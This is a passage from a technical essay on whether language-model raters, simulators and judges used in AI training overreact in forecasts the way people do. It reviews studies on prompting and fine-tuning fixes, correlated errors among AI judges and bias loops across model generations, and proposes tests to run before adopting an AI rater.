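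Human forecasts will also be least adequate for those systems. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's wider safety plan, in which AI systems help humans with oversight once the systems being overseen become powerful enough. The quality of the AI overseers' forecasts therefore matters too.

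## Using AI raters and simulators that overreact too

Developers can also use AI raters, which are language models that give judgments in place of people. Other uses of language models are to simulate the outcomes that hindsight raters see and to look for signs of bias in people's labels. However, language models learned from text by people who overreact, and developers then trained many of them on people's ratings, so they may overreact too.

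People's forecasts can be biased as well as noisy. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) understates this bias by describing human feedback as noisy but fairly unbiased, and AI feedback as the reverse.

### How language models forecast

Early evidence that AI raters overreact too came from stock forecasts. In *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, Chen, Green and colleagues (2024) gave ChatGPT twelve weeks of returns for groups of ten stocks and asked it to rank them by the next week's return. People had ranked the same stocks in online contests. Both people and ChatGPT favoured recent winners, even though stocks that did well one week tended to do slightly worse the next. On a measure of how strongly rankings follow recent returns, ChatGPT scored 38.1 and people 12.1. Part of this gap may be because people also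 had access to news, not just the returns ChatGPT was given.

*Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) repeated the forecasting experiment of Afrouzi and colleagues on six models from 2023 and 2024 that could read charts. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro predicted the next value well, and their forecasts implied a persistence close to the true one. The models the paper classes as smaller (GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash) overreacted much as people do, especially when persistence was low.

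The three larger models also overreacted when forecasting five steps ahead. A model that predicts next week's score well can therefore predict next term's badly. Telling these models what kind of process produced the numbers made their one-step forecasts worse, although the same information had made no difference to people's forecasts.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning*, ran the experiment on the open-weight model Qwen3-32B. They gave the model the past values as a list of numbers and asked how much the series would change over the next one and two steps. The error-revision coefficient b was −0.456 at zero persistence, −0.260 for a random walk, and significantly negative at every level in between.

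Noise can make b negative as well as overreaction, so it helps to look at how much the forecasts varied. At zero persistence, the correct forecast is always 0, but the model's one-step forecasts had a standard deviation of 18.9, close to the series' own 20. The two figures were also close at every other persistence tested up to 0.8, as they would be if the model mostly repeated the latest value. Asking for the change in the series instead of its level may have encouraged this, and may partly explain why Qwen3-32B did worse one step ahead than the larger models in the other study.

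### Prompts and fine-tuning

Telling the model to be rational is the simplest remedy, but it hardly changed b when Gao and colleagues began the prompt with "You are a sophisticated rational investor". A paragraph that described the bias and told the model to avoid it worked better at high persistence, moving b from −0.315 to −0.155 at ρ = 0.8. At zero persistence, b moved only from −0.456 to −0.438, so the warning helped least where the correct response to the latest value is smallest.

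Bini and colleagues also found small gains from prompting. Asking twelve models to answer like a rational investor raised the share of rational responses to questions about beliefs by 3.3 percentage points. Longer instructions did no better in their tests on risky choices, and a summary of common human mistakes made the answers less rational.

Gao and colleagues then fine-tuned the model, training it further on about 30,000 examples that each paired a series with the correct forecast. They used low-rank adaptation, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones, usually less than 1% of the total. The training cost a few hundred dollars.

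The table shows the results on new series. I calculated the correct standard deviations from the formula for the series.

| True persistence (ρ) | b before | b after | Correct SD of one-step forecasts | SD before | SD after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.456 | −0.073 | 0 | 18.9 | 4.0 |
| 0.2 | −0.448 | −0.059 | 4.1 | 21.1 | 6.1 |
| 0.4 | −0.365 | −0.068 | 8.7 | 21.3 | 9.5 |
| 0.6 | −0.362 | −0.045 | 15.0 | 24.9 | 14.8 |
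| 0.8 | −0.315 | −0.003 | 26.7 | 34.5 | 25.9 |
| 1 | −0.260 | −0.027 | no fixed value | 164.3 | 157.1 |

After fine-tuning, b was not significantly different from zero at any level, and the one-step forecasts varied by about the right amount.

The two-step forecasts were less accurate. At zero persistence they should all have been 0, but they averaged 6, with a standard deviation of 12. These errors also make b look better than it should by pulling it towards zero, because the revision is the one-step forecast minus the earlier two-step forecast, and erratic two-step forecasts make the revisions vary more. If the two-step forecasts had been perfect and the one-step forecasts unchanged, b would have been −1. The standard deviations are therefore better evidence of the improvement than b.

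### What the training target teaches

In a second test, Gao and colleagues asked the model to predict next month's return for companies in the S&P 500 from the previous twelve months of returns. Before fine-tuning, an extra percentage point of return in the latest month raised the forecast by 0.394 points. Nobody knows the correct forecast for a share, so the researchers fine-tuned the model on the returns that followed, using data from 2001 to 2011. When they tested it on data from 2016 to 2024, an extra percentage point in the latest month lowered the forecast by 0.120 points.

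The model had learned that recent winners tend to fall back, but it now predicted too large a reversal. In the test period, an extra percentage point of return in the latest month lowered the real return that followed by only 0.048 points. The model's average forecast also rose from 1.1% a month, which matched the real average, to 2.9%. But higher forecasts now went with higher real returns, by about 0.14 points on average for each extra percentage point of forecast. Before fine-tuning, they had gone with slightly lower returns.

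A model trained on real outcomes learns what happened in the training period, including patterns that later weaken. If developers fine-tuned an AI rater only on students who crammed, it might learn that every gain fades and underrate daily practice. The training examples should therefore include lasting and short-lived effects.

Fine-tuning can also change how a model uses text. *Forecasting Supply Chain Disruptions with Foresight Learning* (2026) trained a model on forecasting questions about supply chains. Afterwards, it relied more on base rates and used an explicit forecasting model more often, with the frequency rising from 0.25 to 0.96. Relying more on base rates should help reduce overreaction, although these figures don't measure overreaction.

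### Evidence from newer models

No published study seems to have repeated the persistence experiment on the leading models of late 2026. The closest evidence is *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi 2.5, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7. The models chose chemistry and biology experiments over ten rounds and saw the results after each round. The researchers estimated each model's beliefs about the best ingredients separately from its written reasoning and from its choices.

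If someone responds correctly to evidence, her current belief doesn't predict whether she will next become more or less confident. But the models' high probabilities tended to fall, and their low ones tended to rise. All five overreacted to new results, and the first results moved their beliefs about three times as far as later ones did. The task was to judge an underlying state rather than forecast a series. People often underreact when judging an underlying state, so we can't assume that a model's bias matches a person's.

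Other recent studies suggest that the error depends on the model and the task. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to overshoot in live forecasts of economic statistics, while GPT-5 stayed close to the consensus. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) reported that models give too little weight to weak evidence that contradicts stronger evidence they saw earlier, even when prompted to follow Bayes' rule. Developers therefore need to test the model they plan to use.

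### Three ways to use a model

An AI rater that repeated the latest value would behave like the person who thinks every gain is permanent, and choose cramming 99.8% of the time. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) describes an AI rater's score as the true reward plus a fixed bias that depends on the input.

A model that forecasts well one step ahead could still predict next week's score better than most people. Developers would need separate evidence before relying on its predictions for the end of term.

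A simulator that overreacts will also favour cramming, and the rater may trust its result more than her own forecast because it looks like an observed outcome.

If the simulator is accurate only at short horizons, developers could simulate one week at a time. For example, if true persistence is 0.6 and the simulator uses 0.65 each week, the simulated response after five weeks is 0.65⁵, or about 0.12, fairly close to the correct 0.08. This idea needs testing, partly because *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that models update their beliefs less accurately as an interaction gets longer. Starting a new conversation for each week, with only the current state in the prompt, might help.

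*LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with 391 people in Britain who had read online comments about a disputed topic. The simulated people changed their views more often than the real ones, but by smaller amounts. A user simulator like this could underestimate how strongly a vivid promise affects a real user.

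In the reweighting method of Horter and colleagues, a language model judges which labels reflect a bias. If the model overreacts too, it may rate cramming as the sensible choice and treat votes for daily practice as mistakes. Suppose it gives labels for cramming a β of 0.82 and labels for daily practice a β of 0.18, the reverse of the values that corrected the order earlier. The attempted correction then makes the error worse, raising cramming's learned lead from 0.96 to about 3.5 points.

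### Why cross-checks can fail

Developers often compare several AI judges and trust the labels on which they agree, but the judges' mistakes may overlap. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measure the overlap with

effective number of judges = n / (1 + (n − 1)c)

where n is the number of judges and c is the average correlation between their errors. Their ten main judges, which were five models with two prompts each, had an average correlation of 0.21. That makes them worth about 3.5 independent judges.

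Better models were more accurate but shared more of their remaining errors. On one benchmark, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91 to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were worth about 1.4 independent judges. Choosing models from different companies didn't help much. Adding five weaker models to six leading ones raised the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. These tests used ordinary preference pairs, so the correlations may differ for forecasts.

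*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models also share errors with another type of judge, which the paper calls decision models. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.78 between ChatGPT's and Claude's stock market forecasts. Both models gave too much weight to recent returns, so accuracy alone doesn't explain their agreement.

Checking a person's labels against a model's has the same problem. Suppose developers keep only the labels on which the person and the model agree. The rater in the study-advice example picks cramming 72% of the time, and the random parts of the person's and the model's errors are independent.

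| Second judge | Share of labels kept | Share of kept labels that favour cramming |
|---|---|---|
| Has the same bias as the rater | 60% | 87% |
| Forecasts correctly | 31% | 19% |

If the model shares the rater's bias, the check raises the share of wrong labels from 72% to 87%. A correct forecaster would lower that share to 19%, but developers would have to discard more than two-thirds of the labels. *Judging the Judges* (2026) also warns that filtering out cases where AI judges disagree can discard some where the one dissenting judge is right.

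Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, prove that a method that treats judgments as independent can become arbitrarily confident in a wrong label if the judges share a persistent bias. They recommend tracking two explanations for agreement, that the label is right and that the judges share a bias. Asking for a new label from scratch can sometimes distinguish these explanations when another review can't. For study advice, a student's actual score would be even more useful.

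### How the bias can return in the next model

A system trained on biased ratings may later serve as a rater. For example, the system that recommends cramming 95% of the time after training with an optimisation strength (η) of 3 could be used to rate other systems.

Suppose the developers then use this system to label new pairs, and it chooses cramming as often as it recommends cramming when giving advice. The next reward model learns a lead of 2.88 for cramming, three times the original 0.96. Training a neutral starting model on that reward, with the same optimisation strength, produces a system that recommends cramming more than 99.9% of the time. At η = 1 the preference would stay at 72%, so the growth in this example comes from strong optimisation. Real systems may rate advice differently from how they give it, which could weaken or break the loop.

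People can also carry a model's bias into the next dataset. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) describes hiring experiments in which people adopted the preferences of a moderately biased system almost exactly and resisted only when the bias was extreme. If raters see a model's opinion before they give their own, their labels are no longer an independent check on the model. Developers should therefore collect some human labels without AI help and record which model produced each AI label.

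### A test to run before adopting an AI rater

Developers can test an AI rater more thoroughly than a person, because it can make thousands of forecasts cheaply. The tests should use the same model, prompt and tools as the real ratings will.

1. **Generate new series.** Use persistence levels from 0 to 1. Eliseev and Seleznev (2026), in *Fake Date Tests*, found that none of the models they tested passed checks for bias in forecasts about periods covered by their training data. Newly generated numbers avoid the problem of remembered outcomes.
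2. **Ask about several horizons.** Request forecasts one, two, five and ten steps ahead, and compare each response to the latest value with the correct ρ^h. Check the average and spread of the forecasts as well, since b can hide errors in both.
3. **Change the format.** Show the same data as numbers and as a chart, and ask for both levels and changes. A result that holds in only one format may not carry over to ratings.
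4. **Turn the numbers into text.** Describe invented students, patients or shops whose results follow a known process. Make the temporary effect vivid in some versions and dull in others. Include lasting effects too, so that a model can't pass by always predicting that gains fade.
5. **Ask for ratings as well as forecasts.** Use pairs in which the option with the larger immediate effect has the worse later result. A model may forecast correctly when asked for a number and still choose the more striking answer.
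6. **Compare its errors with people's.** Include real cases with known outcomes, and check whether the model is wrong on the same cases as the human raters. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find shared mistakes.

The pass mark should depend on the decision. In the study-advice example, a rater chooses correctly most of the time if she counts less than about 29% of the fading gain. For a series with ρ = 0.2, that means an implied persistence below about 0.43. With one forecast from each of 500 series and other errors with a standard deviation of 15, the margin of error would be about 0.06. A model with an estimated persistence of 0.30 would pass, but one at 0.40 would need more testing because its margin of error extends above 0.43.

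A simulator should also pass its tests at the longest horizon it will simulate, after running for as many steps as it will in use. For a bias detector, developers need pairs of options where they know which choice is biased, including some pairs where the vivid option really is better.

If the text version collects a series of probabilities, noise can again make a perfect forecaster seem to overreact. Akke and colleagues correct for this by using the previous probability to estimate how beliefs change after the current one, which keeps the same random error from appearing on both sides of the regression. The correct slope for a perfectly rational forecaster is zero, and in a simulation of one, this correction moved the slope from −0.035 to 0.002.
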